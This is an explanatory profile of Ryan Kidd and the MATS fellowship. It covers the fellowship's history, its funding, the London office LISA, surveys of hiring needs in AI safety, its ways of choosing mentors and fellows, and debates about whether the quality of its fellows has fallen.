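# Ryan Kidd on recruiting and training AI safety researchers

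## Ryan Kidd's career and the growth of MATS

Ryan Kidd, an Australian who trained as a physicist, leads MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. He also co-founded the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office that several research groups share, and he advises or sits on the boards of smaller organizations that bring people into the field. He focuses on where researchers come from, who trains them and who pays.

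AI safety is a loose term. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for the British parliament, defines it broadly as ways of mitigating the potential risks of AI. It describes the technical side as mostly designing systems that are reliable and secure and that behave as instructed. MATS began with one part of this, alignment, which is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend.

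In 2021 newcomers had few organized ways to learn how to do AI safety research. Kidd recalled in a June 2024 talk to a Japanese research network that there "wasn't much of a pipeline into the field". In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he wrote that reading alone is not enough, because researchers pass on much of the craft in person without writing it down, and few people can teach it. Training also takes a long time, and many drop out. Without a program, he said, a junior researcher usually applies for a grant, moves to a city with a research community and hopes that a mentor answers emails.

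### From physics to the pilot

Kidd did his physics doctorate at the University of Queensland in Brisbane from 2017 to 2023. From 2018 to 2021 he also organized the university's effective altruism group. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out, by evidence and argument, how to do the most good. Running the group was his first practice at managing people, apart from some years in the scouts. He moved from physics to AI because of effective altruism, according to BlueDot Impact's January 2026 podcast episode *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*. He did a limited amount of alignment research as a student. In his first month in the field, someone told him that newcomers had to work out "what tier of god-tier you are". Kidd took this to mean that a physics PhD and a successful student group did not qualify him for anything.

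Kidd got his start through a trial program at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a group concerned with threats to humanity's survival. SERI described the program in December 2021 under the name "ML (machine learning) Alignment Theory Scholars". Its narrow goal was to get more people working on alignment theory, and researcher Evan Hubinger was the only mentor.

Instead of opening applications, the organizers took five people from the first run of AI Safety Fundamentals, a course by a Cambridge effective altruism group that has since become the training nonprofit BlueDot Impact. Kidd told the podcast Into AI Safety in February 2026 that the five spent six weeks in a part-time online reading group and then about two months on research projects. They did a writing exercise between the two, in which each participant chose a piece of existing research from Hubinger's selection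 to distill and expand. The pieces were usually posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on AI alignment.

Kidd traveled to Berkeley during the pilot, met the organizers and gave them recommendations. They asked him to help run the next round. Kidd, Warlop and Oliver Z (2022) invited applications for it that April in *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*. Oliver Zhang then left to co-found the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, and Victor Warlop left after one more program. Christian Smith joined at about the same time and became Kidd's co-director. According to MATS's *Christian Smith*, he had studied particle physics and pedagogy at Stanford and worked in operations at several organizations.

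Kidd now has the title of co-founder, but he does not take credit for starting MATS. "I didn't found MATS. I didn't co-found MATS," he said in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He named Warlop and Zhang as the founders, and said that he had scaled the program and been the main person setting its strategy since mid-2022. He has the title because he and Smith later formed a separate charity for MATS, which he calls having "refounded" the program. Until then, MATS was not a legal entity and worked through fiscal sponsors, established nonprofits that receive money on a project's behalf, but it outgrew that arrangement after a couple of years.

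In February 2026, Kidd's profile on the MATS website, *Ryan Kidd*, still listed him as co-executive director. By June, MATS listed him as chief executive, president and co-founder, and Smith as chief operating officer and co-founder. Outside MATS, Kidd sits on the board of Catalyze Impact, which helps people start AI safety nonprofits, and advises five other organizations, among them Pivotal Research, which runs a fellowship in London, and Black in AI Safety and Ethics. Since 2023 he has also awarded grants through the funding platform Manifund.

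### Money

Grants from one foundation, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), funded the early cohorts. It recommended $195,000 for the first program and $1,008,127 for the second, according to its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*. Kidd remembers about 30 participants in the second round, which works out to about $34,000 each. Open Philanthropy then recommended $1,538,000 for the third cohort and $1,240,840 for the fourth, bringing its total for the four rounds to roughly $4 million by 2023.

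The second program ran in the summer of 2022, when money for AI safety was unusually easy to get. Much of it came from the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that November. Kidd says that MATS never took FTX money and is one of the few training projects from that summer still running. On Into AI Safety he gave two reasons for its survival. One, which is plausible, is that he and Smith wanted a human resources department and a complaints policy when some similar projects considered such things a nuisance.

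The other, more awkward reason is that Kidd had set out to learn how Open Philanthropy decided what research to fund and to build a better version of that process inside MATS. He assembled a committee of the experts whom the foundation consulted or would consult, and chose mentors on their advice. The foundation liked the system and gave more money. Jacob Haimes, who hosts the podcast, called this at least an orange flag, since it sounded as if MATS picked its mentors to please its funder. Kidd denied it. He conceded that in the early days MATS had often discussed with the foundation's grant managers which research they wanted to support, but said it had made these choices without consulting them for at least two and a half years. He added that some other funders were pickier.

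Both halves of that answer can be true, because a funder doesn't need to intervene in the choice of mentors if the people choosing are the ones it would have asked anyway. But this arrangement makes the foundation's continued support weak evidence that MATS chooses mentors well, since both rely on much the same opinions.

### What a fellow gets

The main program lasts 12 weeks, in Berkeley or London. In February 2026 Kidd said that MATS had added Washington, DC as a third site. Each fellow joins a stream, a group that works under one mentor or team on their topic. Each fellow also has a research manager, a MATS staff member who helps define the project, keeps it moving and clears obstacles. Seminars and workshops bring the streams together. Kidd thinks this mixing matters because fellows who arrive knowing one narrow topic would otherwise struggle to see where the open questions are or how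 to get a job afterward.

MATS pays a stipend of $1,250 a week, or $15,000 over the program, and provides lunches and dinners. Fellows in Berkeley get housing, and those in London get a housing allowance. Fellows are not employees; MATS supplies the office, the mentor and the community. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the fellows' grants come from a third party.

Fellows also have a budget for compute, the rented processing time and model access that their experiments use. MATS now sets it at $2,000 a week, or $24,000 over 12 weeks, double the $12,000 that Kidd and his interviewer discussed in January 2026. A fellow has to propose a project that needs the money, which is not paid out as cash. Kidd said that most fellows spend far less than the limit and that the few who have needed more could ask for it. He did not think compute held back anyone in the program.

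After the 12 weeks comes an optional extension of six to twelve months, which is also funded. MATS says it accepts more than 80 percent of fellows into the extension, and Kidd said in January that about 75 percent go on to it. Most fellows therefore spend closer to a year in the program. Kidd credits the extension with a lot of the strongest follow-up research.

MATS has widened its subject matter a good deal since the pilot and now takes fellows in seven tracks. One is still theory, and the others cover hands-on experiments with models, AI governance, forecasts of how AI will develop, the security of the hardware and software that AI runs on, catastrophic biological risk, and the founding of new organizations. The program's name has changed along with its subject matter. It became ML Alignment and Theory Scholars, and Kidd's biography now expands MATS as Machine Alignment, Transparency,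 and Security.

### How large it has become

Kidd said in his June 2024 talk that MATS had supported 213 participants, along with 47 mentors, over its first five programs, the fifth of which ended in early 2024. In January 2026 he put the total at 446 fellows, which he said excluded another 200 to 300 people who had gone through training courses that MATS helped to run. By September 2026 MATS was reporting that 631 researchers had "participated" since late 2021, without defining the term.

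The last total probably doesn't include the training courses. If it did, the change in counting would explain part of the apparent jump of 185 in eight months. MATS had planned a summer 2026 program of 120 fellows, its largest yet, and another cohort was already under way in January. Those two cohorts could account for most or all of the increase.

The number of mentors grew along with the number of fellows. The April 2022 announcement listed six mentors. By that autumn, SERI was advertising 17 for the winter cohort, including Neel Nanda, who works on the inner mechanisms of language models, and Dan Hendrycks, Zhang's co-founder at the Center for AI Safety. Kidd expected 50 to 60 mentors for summer 2026 and planned three programs that year instead of the usual two.

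Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS had been doubling every year over its entire history. He most likely meant MATS's own staff, because he made the remark while listing organizations that were hiring fast, including the safety nonprofit FAR.AI and a research team at the AI company Anthropic. The number of fellows has grown more slowly than that lately. It took nearly two years to go from 213 to 446, while doubling every year would have brought it past 800.

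### An office in London

LISA grew out of a shortage of jobs for people finishing MATS. In *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, Fox, Brozowski and colleagues wrote that many strong scholars struggled to find AI safety jobs at the end of the fellowship because existing organizations and universities had too few. Some carried on alone with grants. Fox and colleagues argued that researchers get less done on their own, and that anyone who wants to start an organization has to find co-founders and set up a legal entity before doing any research. A shared office could offer company and take over part of the paperwork.

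Kidd and Smith founded the office with James Fox, Mike Brozowski, Joe Murray and Nina Wolff-Ingham, and it opened in September 2023. The founders favoured London partly because the large AI companies all had offices there, which they said was true of no other city outside the San Francisco Bay Area. The British government had also taken an interest in AI safety, with a summit and an institute devoted to it. Britain's immigration rules were easier on researchers than those of the United States, which mattered to MATS because it was already sending fellows to London for the extension phase. The founders also thought London had many people who would not move to California because of partners, family or preference.

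The first residents included BlueDot Impact, the research company Leap Labs and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. The MATS extension, the engineering course ARENA and the research program LASR Labs also used the space for training. Individual researchers with ties to Oxford, Cambridge, Imperial College and Anthropic had desks there too. Short-term visitors paid nothing, and long-term residents paid according to their means.

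The founders considered the objection that the best people would get industry jobs anyway and wouldn't need an office like LISA. They replied that they counted a resident's move into an industry safety job as a success, and that companies were ignoring many lines of research that someone should continue. As evidence that the office worked, Fox and colleagues said that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British government's institute had hired residents. They gave no numbers, and people good enough to get a desk at LISA might well have been hired anyway.

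Open Philanthropy funds both LISA and MATS. In November 2023 it granted LISA £640,000 over two years (*London Initiative for Safe AI London Coworking Space*), and it later gave £563,600 toward general costs (*London Initiative for Safe AI General Support*). Its largest grant to LISA, in March 2025, was £1,268,000, or about $1.65 million (*London Initiative for Safe AI*, 2025).

By then LISA had grown from a project of six people into a registered British charity. It joined the official register on January 14, 2025, according to the Charity Commission's *SAFE AI LONDON LTD*, and a few weeks later it was advertising for a chief executive at £95,000 to £125,000 a year, based at its premises at Old Street in east London. The Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD* lists six trustees as of 2026, with Charles Ciumei, a barrister, as chair. Kidd is the only trustee from the original team.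 Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, which runs a similar shared office in Berkeley, is also a trustee. In spring 2026 LISA was hosting a conversation with the philosopher Will MacAskill and a talk on automating research into AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they turn out to be untrustworthy.

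## Which people AI safety teams lack, and how newcomers should plan

MATS trains people for other organizations to hire, so it needs to know what kind of people those organizations want. In the winter and spring of 2024, its staff interviewed 31 people about this, for half an hour to two hours each. MATS published the results that May as *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*. Carson Jones and a colleague who writes as yams did most of the work. Kidd planned, managed and edited the project, and McKenna Fitzgerald advised.

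The project began as a check on a common claim that AI safety mainly lacks research leaders. The interviewers found the claim only partly true. Mid-sized organizations did want more leadership, though they often needed managers more than thinkers, and small ones usually had a founder with plenty of ideas. The interviewees, whom Kidd has since described as lab leads and hiring managers, also included funders, social scientists and policy experts. All spoke anonymously. The write-up summarizes their consensus and refers to "most" or "few" organizations without giving counts, so nobody outside MATS can tell how many people held a given view.

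### Three types of researcher

The authors sorted the skills that people asked for into three types. They meant the types as a rough guide, since experienced researchers often fit more than one.

A connector turns theoretical arguments about AI risk into new lines of experimental work. Kidd and his coauthors gave Buck Shlegeris of the nonprofit Redwood Research, known for work on AI control, as one example. Connectors take a long time to develop because, in their view, people get better at reasoning about AI safety mostly by doing it in conversation with others who do it well.

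An iterator advances an existing line of work by running experiments quickly and learning from the results. The main example was Ethan Perez of Anthropic. Iterators are easier to spot because they have usually proved themselves as engineers or scientists elsewhere. Even inexperienced iterators can help a team with many experiments to run.

An amplifier knows enough about research to follow it but mainly manages people and projects. MATS's research managers fit this description. Kidd told Into AI Safety that he somewhat identifies with the role too, having found that his own research involved less contact with people than he wanted.

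Demand varied with the kind of organization and its size, measured in full-time equivalent (FTE) staff:

| Where | Most wanted | Next | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers | They have a backlog of experiments |
| Organizations under 10 FTE | Iterators | Machine learning engineers | The founders supply the ideas and usually the management |
| Organizations of 10 to 30 FTE | Amplifiers | Iterators | Growing teams need managers |
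| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors | Funders prefer work on established agendas |

Academics also mostly wanted iterators, but they valued connectors more than the companies or small organizations did. One author said in the comments that many interviewees had asked for something like 50 iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors. Yet many MATS applicants hoped to be connectors. One interviewee said that plenty of "idea guys" don't have very good ideas. MATS decided to favor iterators in selection and to avoid screening out amplifiers.

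Readers raised several objections. One compared asking an existing organization how many connectors it needs to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The author agreed that the study offered little information about founding new organizations. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of language models, wrote that managers were the most important people the team was trying to hire. The author replied that one manager makes room for five to ten more iterators. A team can therefore need a manager most urgently and still hire more iterators than managers.

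Another commenter objected to the word "technical". The authors had defined technical AI safety as research that mainly studies the current technological paradigm, and they preferred theory with a basis in experiments. The commenter pointed out that this excludes careful philosophy and pure mathematics, which is as technical as research gets. The commenter worried more that experimental work draws people because progress there is easier, like searching for lost keys under a streetlight, and thought newcomers should be warned. Another reader partly agreed, but thought that interpretability researchers could address some of the hard problems.

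The copy of the report on the Effective Altruism Forum has a broader definition that covers "current and future technological paradigms", and a note that there are few openings for theorists whose work does not build on present methods. These changes address part of the complaint about wording. The larger worry remains, because a survey of employers and funders can't show whether they are looking in the right place.

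### How the answers changed

In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS Research interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, this time including some in governance. Teichman presented the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. Technical organizations still strongly preferred iterators, but most expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the daily work of running experiments. A reader who asked how well the 2024 findings had held up was told that MATS had not formally checked, but that the three types still seemed sound and the emphasis was shifting.

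In January 2026, Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that amplifiers would probably be the type most in demand within a year or two. He reasoned that coding agents (AI systems that write and run software with little supervision) reduce the technical skill a researcher needs, so managing people and teams of AI systems becomes the scarcer skill.

Some later evidence supports Kidd's view. In *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers. It's generalists* (2026), Topaz and colleagues wrote that research openings attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other openings often attract five or fewer out of hundreds of applications. They expected research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, compared with about 300 in programs for everyone else. Their "generalists" include founders, chiefs of staff and operations staff, so they overlap only partly with amplifiers. The hiring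 figures are based on experience and anecdote, and the post also announced a new residency for generalists, which gave them a reason to stress the gap.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, April 2026) reviewed about three years of posts and documents and found research managers particularly scarce. Zurek warned that most of the review relies heavily on Kidd and MATS, and both Kidd and Topaz gave feedback on it. *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, published in January 2026 by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, also describes research management as a bottleneck. That article summarizes a conversation with Kidd, although 80,000 Hours says other leaders tell it much the same. Both sources rely too heavily on Kidd to count as independent confirmation.

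They make it plausible that good managers are hard to find, but none of them shows that organizations now want more amplifiers than iterators, or that coding agents caused the shortage. The deadline for Kidd's prediction is early 2028.

People also disagree about who could fill the gap. Topaz and colleagues think motivated junior people can learn fairly fast. *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* suggests that the field lacks experienced generalists and may already have plenty of junior ones. Several participants in that inquiry thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, while professional judgment takes years to develop. If they are right, training more juniors will do little to ease the shortage in the near term.

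### Why teams with money cannot hire

Hiring managers tell Kidd that they have money and clearly need staff but cannot find people who meet their standard. Meanwhile, people retrain for AI safety and cannot get jobs. Kidd attributes both problems to a shortage of people who can supervise.

Employers prize research taste, the judgment to pick a promising problem, scope a project sensibly and set priorities without constant guidance. Kidd thinks people often need an apprenticeship to learn it, but few researchers can offer one, and each can take on only so many juniors before supervision suffers. He said some managers at OpenAI had 10 to 20 people reporting to them and one on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18.

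Each new hire therefore takes some of a senior researcher's time. Kidd said that once a team reaches a certain size, it has to ask whether a candidate is good enough to justify that time and could soon manage others. Teams end up turning away people they could afford to pay, and those people miss the experience that would have made them easier to hire and, later, able to supervise.

Teichman's interviewees described much the same thing. Because a hiring mistake wastes scarce supervision, they looked for people who needed little of it and relied on references from researchers they trusted. This account also favors MATS, which provides mentors who can give those references.

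Kidd made a similar argument when Arb, a research consultancy, evaluated AI Safety Camp, a part-time online research program. He objected to comparing the $40,000 cost of training a good new researcher with the $80,000 a year it takes to fund an independent one, since researchers must be trained before anyone can fund them. Kidd believed that a lack of training and mentorship limited the supply of researchers more than a lack of money did. He wrote that the field's "carrying capacity" depended largely on research leads, people who can define and run useful projects, and that Arb should have counted the leads whom such programs help to develop. Neel Nanda, for instance, credits MATS with helping him become a research lead. Sam Holton of Arb agreed that counting leads would be a valuable follow-up. Arb had treated effects it could not measure well as negligible to keep its estimate conservative.

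An organizer of the camp was less sure that mentorship was the main limit. The camp has many more research leads than MATS has mentors because it sets a lower bar for them. This lets it run a much bigger program, though some leads are learning as they go. The shortage of mentors therefore depends partly on how good a mentor has to be.

Organizations also fail to hire people for reasons other than supervision. Teichman found that some large organizations could have taken on more people but had internal limits on headcount. Zurek noted that even the best ways of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately well, and that reviewers have little time for each application, so programs probably reject some good people more or less by chance.

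Kidd estimates that the whole field has 2,000 to 4,000 full-time-equivalent workers, and research fellowships alone expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. Some people attend more than one fellowship and others return to their studies, but the field could hardly employ that many new people every year.

AI may make matters worse for beginners. Teichman's interviewees said that senior engineers get far more out of coding agents because they notice when code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it and end up with tangled code that someone has to rewrite. Organizations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. If they stop hiring juniors, fewer people will get the practice they need to become senior researchers. Kidd sees one advantage for young people, who have often used the newest tools more than their older colleagues.

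Some interviewees found three-month fellowships too short to tell who can work independently, while others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them screen four to five times as many candidates. Interviewees also suggested that each fellow's mentor complete a standard evaluation of qualities such as research taste, speed and independence.

### Planning around an unknown date

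A newcomer has to decide whether to start contributing now or spend years building skills first. The answer depends partly on when developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Kidd proposed a way to decide in his 2023 post *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, which he wrote in 30 minutes after a few hours' thought. He had seen people conclude that AGI was close and drop everything for research that would be useful only if they were right, often without the skills to make much difference.

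The argmax of a function is the input that gives the largest output. If plans A, B and C score 3, 7 and 5, the maximum is 7 and the argmax is B. Kidd's method has four steps:

1. Write down how likely you think it is that AGI arrives in 2027, 2032 and 2042.
2. For each year, write the plan you would follow if you were certain of that date.
3. Estimate how much each plan would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe.
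4. Multiply each estimate by the probability of its year, and work toward the plan with the highest result.

The method assumes that people can make these estimates at least roughly, and that the best plan differs from year to year. Kidd suspected the best plan does differ for most people without research experience. A doctorate in a top lab, for example, makes most people better at some parts of research but takes years. He warned readers not to adjust their probabilities to justify a plan they already liked.

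The numbers below are only illustrative. Suppose a reader in 2023 puts the chances of AGI arriving in the three years at 30, 40 and 30 percent. Each middle column shows how much good the plans would do, in arbitrary units, if AGI came in that year.

| Plan made for | 2027 | 2032 | 2042 | Score by Kidd's steps | Expected value over all years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
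| 2032 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 2042 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Kidd's steps count only what a plan achieves if AGI comes in the year the plan was made for, so the 2032 plan scores highest, at 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. But a plan can still do some good if AGI comes at another date, and counting that too makes the 2042 plan best, at 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.7. Kidd partly allowed for this with the "~" in his title, which stands for blending the plans. He recommended blending mainly to people who dislike risk, but someone indifferent to risk should also count the good a plan does at other dates.

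One commenter also thought that people overestimate how long they need to train, since a few had done useful work within their first year. The same commenter argued that being one researcher among 300 counts for more than being one among 1,500, which favors starting early. Others noted that forecast dates for AGI kept moving closer, and that a rush into doctorates would leave the field with less research in the meantime. Another objection was that people who plan as if the date were certain have no reason to gather evidence about it, or about how much they could achieve if AGI came at another time. Revisiting the plan later then helps little, because they have learned nothing new about either. A commenter also advised people who have never tried research to test whether it suits them before committing to a long degree.

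A reader who expected AGI within five years asked why Kidd had picked those dates. Kidd replied that they were a good default spread given opinion in the community, and that anyone could choose others. A newcomer would now have to choose different dates, since 2027 is about to begin.

### Kidd's timelines and the field's portfolio

According to an undated Foresight Institute profile, Kidd thought AI able to do most human tasks was likely within 10 to 20 years. In January 2026 he gave 2033 as his central estimate for AGI, with a 20 percent chance by 2028, and said he wouldn't bet against 2030. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* puts the Metaculus forecast as of February 2026 at 25 percent by 2029 and 50 percent by 2033. This is close to Kidd's estimate but doesn't independently support it, because he took his figures largely from Metaculus, a forecasting site. In an undated forum comment,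 he wrote that he thinks AGI is near but gave no year.

Kidd still wants people to concentrate on what happens before 2033, because an earlier arrival leaves less time for research and policy and may be more dangerous. Like his exercise, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* separates how likely a date is from how much people can achieve if it is correct. It argues that the usual case for prioritizing early dates leaves out major reasons to prioritize later ones.

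Kidd wants the field to pursue a portfolio of research agendas. He compares MATS to an index fund, and he complained to The Cognitive Revolution that AI safety had historically gone "really kind of argmaxy" on its agendas, concentrating on whichever looked best. His advice to individuals is compatible with this as long as they differ in skills and forecasts. Newcomers who have similar skills and read the same forecasts will choose much the same plan, a problem Kidd saw in 2023 when he asked readers to consider what would happen if everyone followed his method. Funders and programs therefore have to supply some of the variety, as MATS tries to do when it picks mentors.

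Kidd does not want an even spread of researchers. He thinks the field's central research bets are its best ones, and that a strong iterator who left them to look for a new paradigm would do harm. He thinks new ideas should come mostly from experienced researchers, including experts from other fields.

The portfolio can also include research that might take people decades. Kidd thinks AI could make that work much faster if people have laid the groundwork. Critics say that any AI capable enough to help would already be dangerous. Kidd answers that the coding agent Claude Code is a counterexample in software engineering, though he concedes that alignment may require research taste that such systems lacked in January 2026. If he is right about the speed-up, his 2023 exercise separates the plans too sharply, because work begun for 2042 could be useful much sooner.

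## How MATS chooses mentors and fellows, and what its alumni do

Kidd picked the mentors for the second MATS program himself. He told Into AI Safety that he chose people whose writing had influenced him and people who worked near him in Berkeley in early 2022. When he then got funding for 60 fellows, about twice as many as before, he began to worry that choosing mentors this way would steer a young field arbitrarily.

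He replaced it with what he calls a chain of trust. If MATS can't judge something well, it relies on people who can. Experienced researchers rate would-be mentors, and the mentors choose the fellows.

### Choosing mentors

The committee that rates mentors has 20 to 40 members, including researchers, strategists and heads of organizations. For summer 2026, 275 people applied to be mentors and 30 advisers reviewed them. MATS accepted roughly the top 10 percent outright and rejected roughly the bottom 40 percent.

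Staff decided on the half in between. They kept or dropped returning mentors based on ratings from the fellows and staff who had worked with them. For new mentors, they listed research agendas they thought deserved more support, chose applicants to cover those, and filled the remaining places on merit. MATS rejected about 80 percent of applicants overall. Kidd said at least 100 of the rejected applicants are good enough to mentor, and that he passes their names to other programs.

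In January 2026 Kidd gave The Cognitive Revolution a rough breakdown of the current program by topic. Evaluations, which test what AI models can do and how they behave, made up 27 percent. Interpretability accounted for 26 percent, oversight and control 18, agency 12, governance 10 and security 9. The figures add up to 102 because he was rounding. "Agency" covers the theory of how agents reason, cooperation between AI systems, and the possibility that AI is sentient.

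Interpretability used to take up more of the program. It featured in 52 percent of fellows' presentations in winter 2023–24, according to MATS's retrospective on that cohort. Governance has stayed at about the same share for two years. Kidd said this is because other fellowships already specialize in it and the committee tends to rate governance researchers lower, even though several of its members work on governance themselves. He suspects good governance research is harder to do, because it is less obvious what anyone could act on.

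Kidd models MATS on an index fund, which buys a slice of the whole market because its managers don't claim to know which companies will do best. But an index fund's weights come from prices set by a huge number of buyers and sellers, while MATS's come from a few dozen experts and its own staff. Any blind spot those experts share will show up in the portfolio. Kidd accepts that the committee may be biased, which is one reason staff make some picks to add variety.

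The labels can also make the portfolio look more varied than it is. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field argues, went through the five agency mentors in one recent cohort and found only two who worked on what agency is and how it arises. The commenter thought an earlier, smaller cohort had about six such mentors.

### Choosing fellows

Mentors look for different things, so the tests for applicants have varied by stream. Many streams used a CV review and a timed coding test from the company CodeSignal. Others set their own task. Neel Nanda's applicants spend about 10 hours on a small interpretability project, with AI tools allowed, and present their findings. Kidd likes this kind of test best because it is closest to the actual research. MATS will hire contractors or build an automated first screen so that a mentor doesn't have to mark hundreds of entries.

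MATS made the process more uniform for summer 2026. According to an unsigned analysis that appears to come from inside MATS, about 2,200 people applied, and a language model screened out those who clearly fell short. Language models then scored the rest against written criteria. About 600 people went on to apply to particular streams, whose mentors ranked them, and about 120 received offers.

For the track in hands-on experimental research, the score was a weighted average:

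- Overall score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills
- Technical execution = 0.50 × machine learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

MATS also multiplied the research score by 1.0, 0.85 or 0.60, depending on whether the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the chosen streams, adjacent to them or distant. If three applicants each scored 80 out of 100 on everything, the one with direct experience would keep an overall score of 80, the one from an adjacent field would drop to 74, and the one from a distant field would drop to 64. This makes sense for a mentor who needs someone useful within 12 weeks, but it penalizes experts from other fields, even though Kidd thinks new ideas often come from them.

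The formula has no separate term for understanding why AI might be dangerous, although applicants wrote about their motivation at the first stage. Kidd said in January that MATS gives little weight to breadth of knowledge, mostly because mentors don't ask for it, and that this may be a weakness.

The coding test has turned out to be less useful than it looked. *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, from the same set of unsigned analyses, compared test scores with mentors' later ratings of 76, 106 and 93 fellows in three successive cohorts. It advised against using the test to score applicants, and said that MATS should keep it only if it had a purpose other than predicting mentors' ratings. However, the comparison covers only people who were admitted. If most low scorers had already been rejected, the test could be a fair first filter and still fail to distinguish between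 those who remained.

The median fellow is 27, about 20 percent have no degree yet, and about 15 percent already have a doctorate. Kidd said that people with earlier research experience do much better in the program on average. MATS deliberately picks the strongest applicants rather than those it could help most, because it wants people who will soon lead research and supervise others.

### Has the quality of fellows fallen?

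MATS has become much harder to get into. In a comment under his November 2025 post *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd wrote that MATS accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022, the first program with open applications. In summer 2025 it accepted 4.3 percent of those who started an application, or about 7 percent of those who completed every stage. The acceptance rate for mentors fell from 100 percent in summer 2022 to 27 percent for the winter 2026 program.

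Kidd gave these figures in an argument with Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong. Kidd's post had claimed that the field could grow quickly without lowering its quality, because programs such as MATS could enforce high standards. Habryka replied that the many rejected applicants stay around, and that people who feel entitled to a place learn to imitate whatever the selectors look for, which makes every signal of talent less reliable. Kidd answered that the bar at MATS had risen with every program for four years and that he felt little pressure from rejected applicants to lower it.

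Habryka was astonished, because he thought it "very very obvious" that the typical fellow had been getting worse for several cohorts. He wrote that by the end of a program, half the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future). He thought later fellows might be better machine learning researchers than the early ones but contributed less to the field.

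Kidd said that mentor ratings, job placements and CodeSignal scores had all consistently improved, though he had no charts ready. He thought the claim about half the fellows was wrong, and that Habryka was noticing a shift from theory to experiments, which Kidd considers a good thing. The share of fellows who are strong connectors seemed to have fallen, but he believed their number had generally grown as the program got bigger. MATS had often tried reading groups and workshops on AI safety strategy, but few fellows took much interest.

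None of this persuaded Habryka. He would expect the acceptance rate to fall if more people were trying to game the process, and Kidd agreed that the rate proved nothing on its own. Habryka found the mentor ratings more interesting but wanted to see them separately for each mentor. If MATS had taken on more mentors who mainly want machine learning skill, average ratings could rise while fellows' understanding of the problem got worse. He added that the employers with the most money want the same skill, so placements would rise too.

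Habryka is right that Kidd's measures mostly track technical ability. The later finding about CodeSignal further weakens one of them, since a higher average score is only weak evidence of how well fellows will do research. But Habryka offered only his impressions, and his figure of half looks too high compared with the account of someone who saw more of the program.

That person was a fellow in the fourth cohort (summer 2023) and the eighth (summer 2025). The fellow guessed that quality had gone down slightly. The fourth cohort had more very impressive people and more very incompetent ones. Some fellows in the eighth seemed never to have thought much about existential risk, but most were very concerned about it. The fellow remembered having to take an introductory safety course before the fourth program but not the eighth.

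Another commenter suggested that this was a change in the spread of ability, because early fellows came in through a strong interest in what was then a niche subject and later ones were chosen for their coding skills. The average fellow could have improved while the number of exceptional ones fell. If a few people do most of the important work, the later cohorts could still achieve less overall.

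The fellow proposed a closed-book test on the basic arguments for AI risk. One critic replied that people can build good tools for safety research without believing in existential risk, and that senior researchers already have more good ideas than they can carry out. Someone else answered that people who don't care about the risk will take the best-paid job, which won't be in safety. Mentors choose people who can finish a project, so only MATS has much reason to ask what a fellow will do afterward. With so many applicants for each place, MATS could probably select for motivation without giving up much skill, although applicants would soon learn the expected answers.

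Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, objected instead to the choice of mentors. He wrote under Kidd's post that MATS had got rid of nearly all the mentors working on the real problems in technical alignment and replaced them with people working on easy, useless ones. Kidd replied that Gillen had two mentors in mind, which Gillen confirmed. Kidd thought both did important research and called the decision about them tough. The committee that advised on it included experts in their field, and MATS had also considered feedback from past fellows. One of the two had seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a research fellow. Kidd had offered both help with hiring.

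Gillen later called his comment a low-effort criticism and described MATS as the most impressively well-run organization he had encountered. He said it supported good research overall and thanked Kidd for engaging with his criticisms at length. But he still thought that the field as a whole had its priorities wrong, and that Kidd had a duty to do better than that and couldn't use deferring to a committee as an excuse. This is a fundamental objection to the index fund approach, because a program that follows expert opinion can't correct that opinion when it's wrong.

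### What fellows produce

MATS published detailed retrospectives on several early cohorts. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, 63 fellows worked with 20 mentors. Former fellows gave the new fellows' research plans a median score of 76 out of 100, and audiences gave their talks a median of 86. Mentors rated their likelihood of recommending MATS to other researchers at 8.2 out of 10. At the end of the program, more than 60 percent of fellows still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment, and fellows were more worried about funding than they had been at the start.

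After one earlier summer program, mentors rated how much they wanted each fellow's research to continue, and gave 94 percent of fellows at least 7 out of 10, according to MATS. A reader pointed out that people tend to score generously, and that companies usually treat a 7 or 8 from a customer as neutral. Most of these numbers measure satisfaction, and a well-run program can satisfy people without changing anyone's career.

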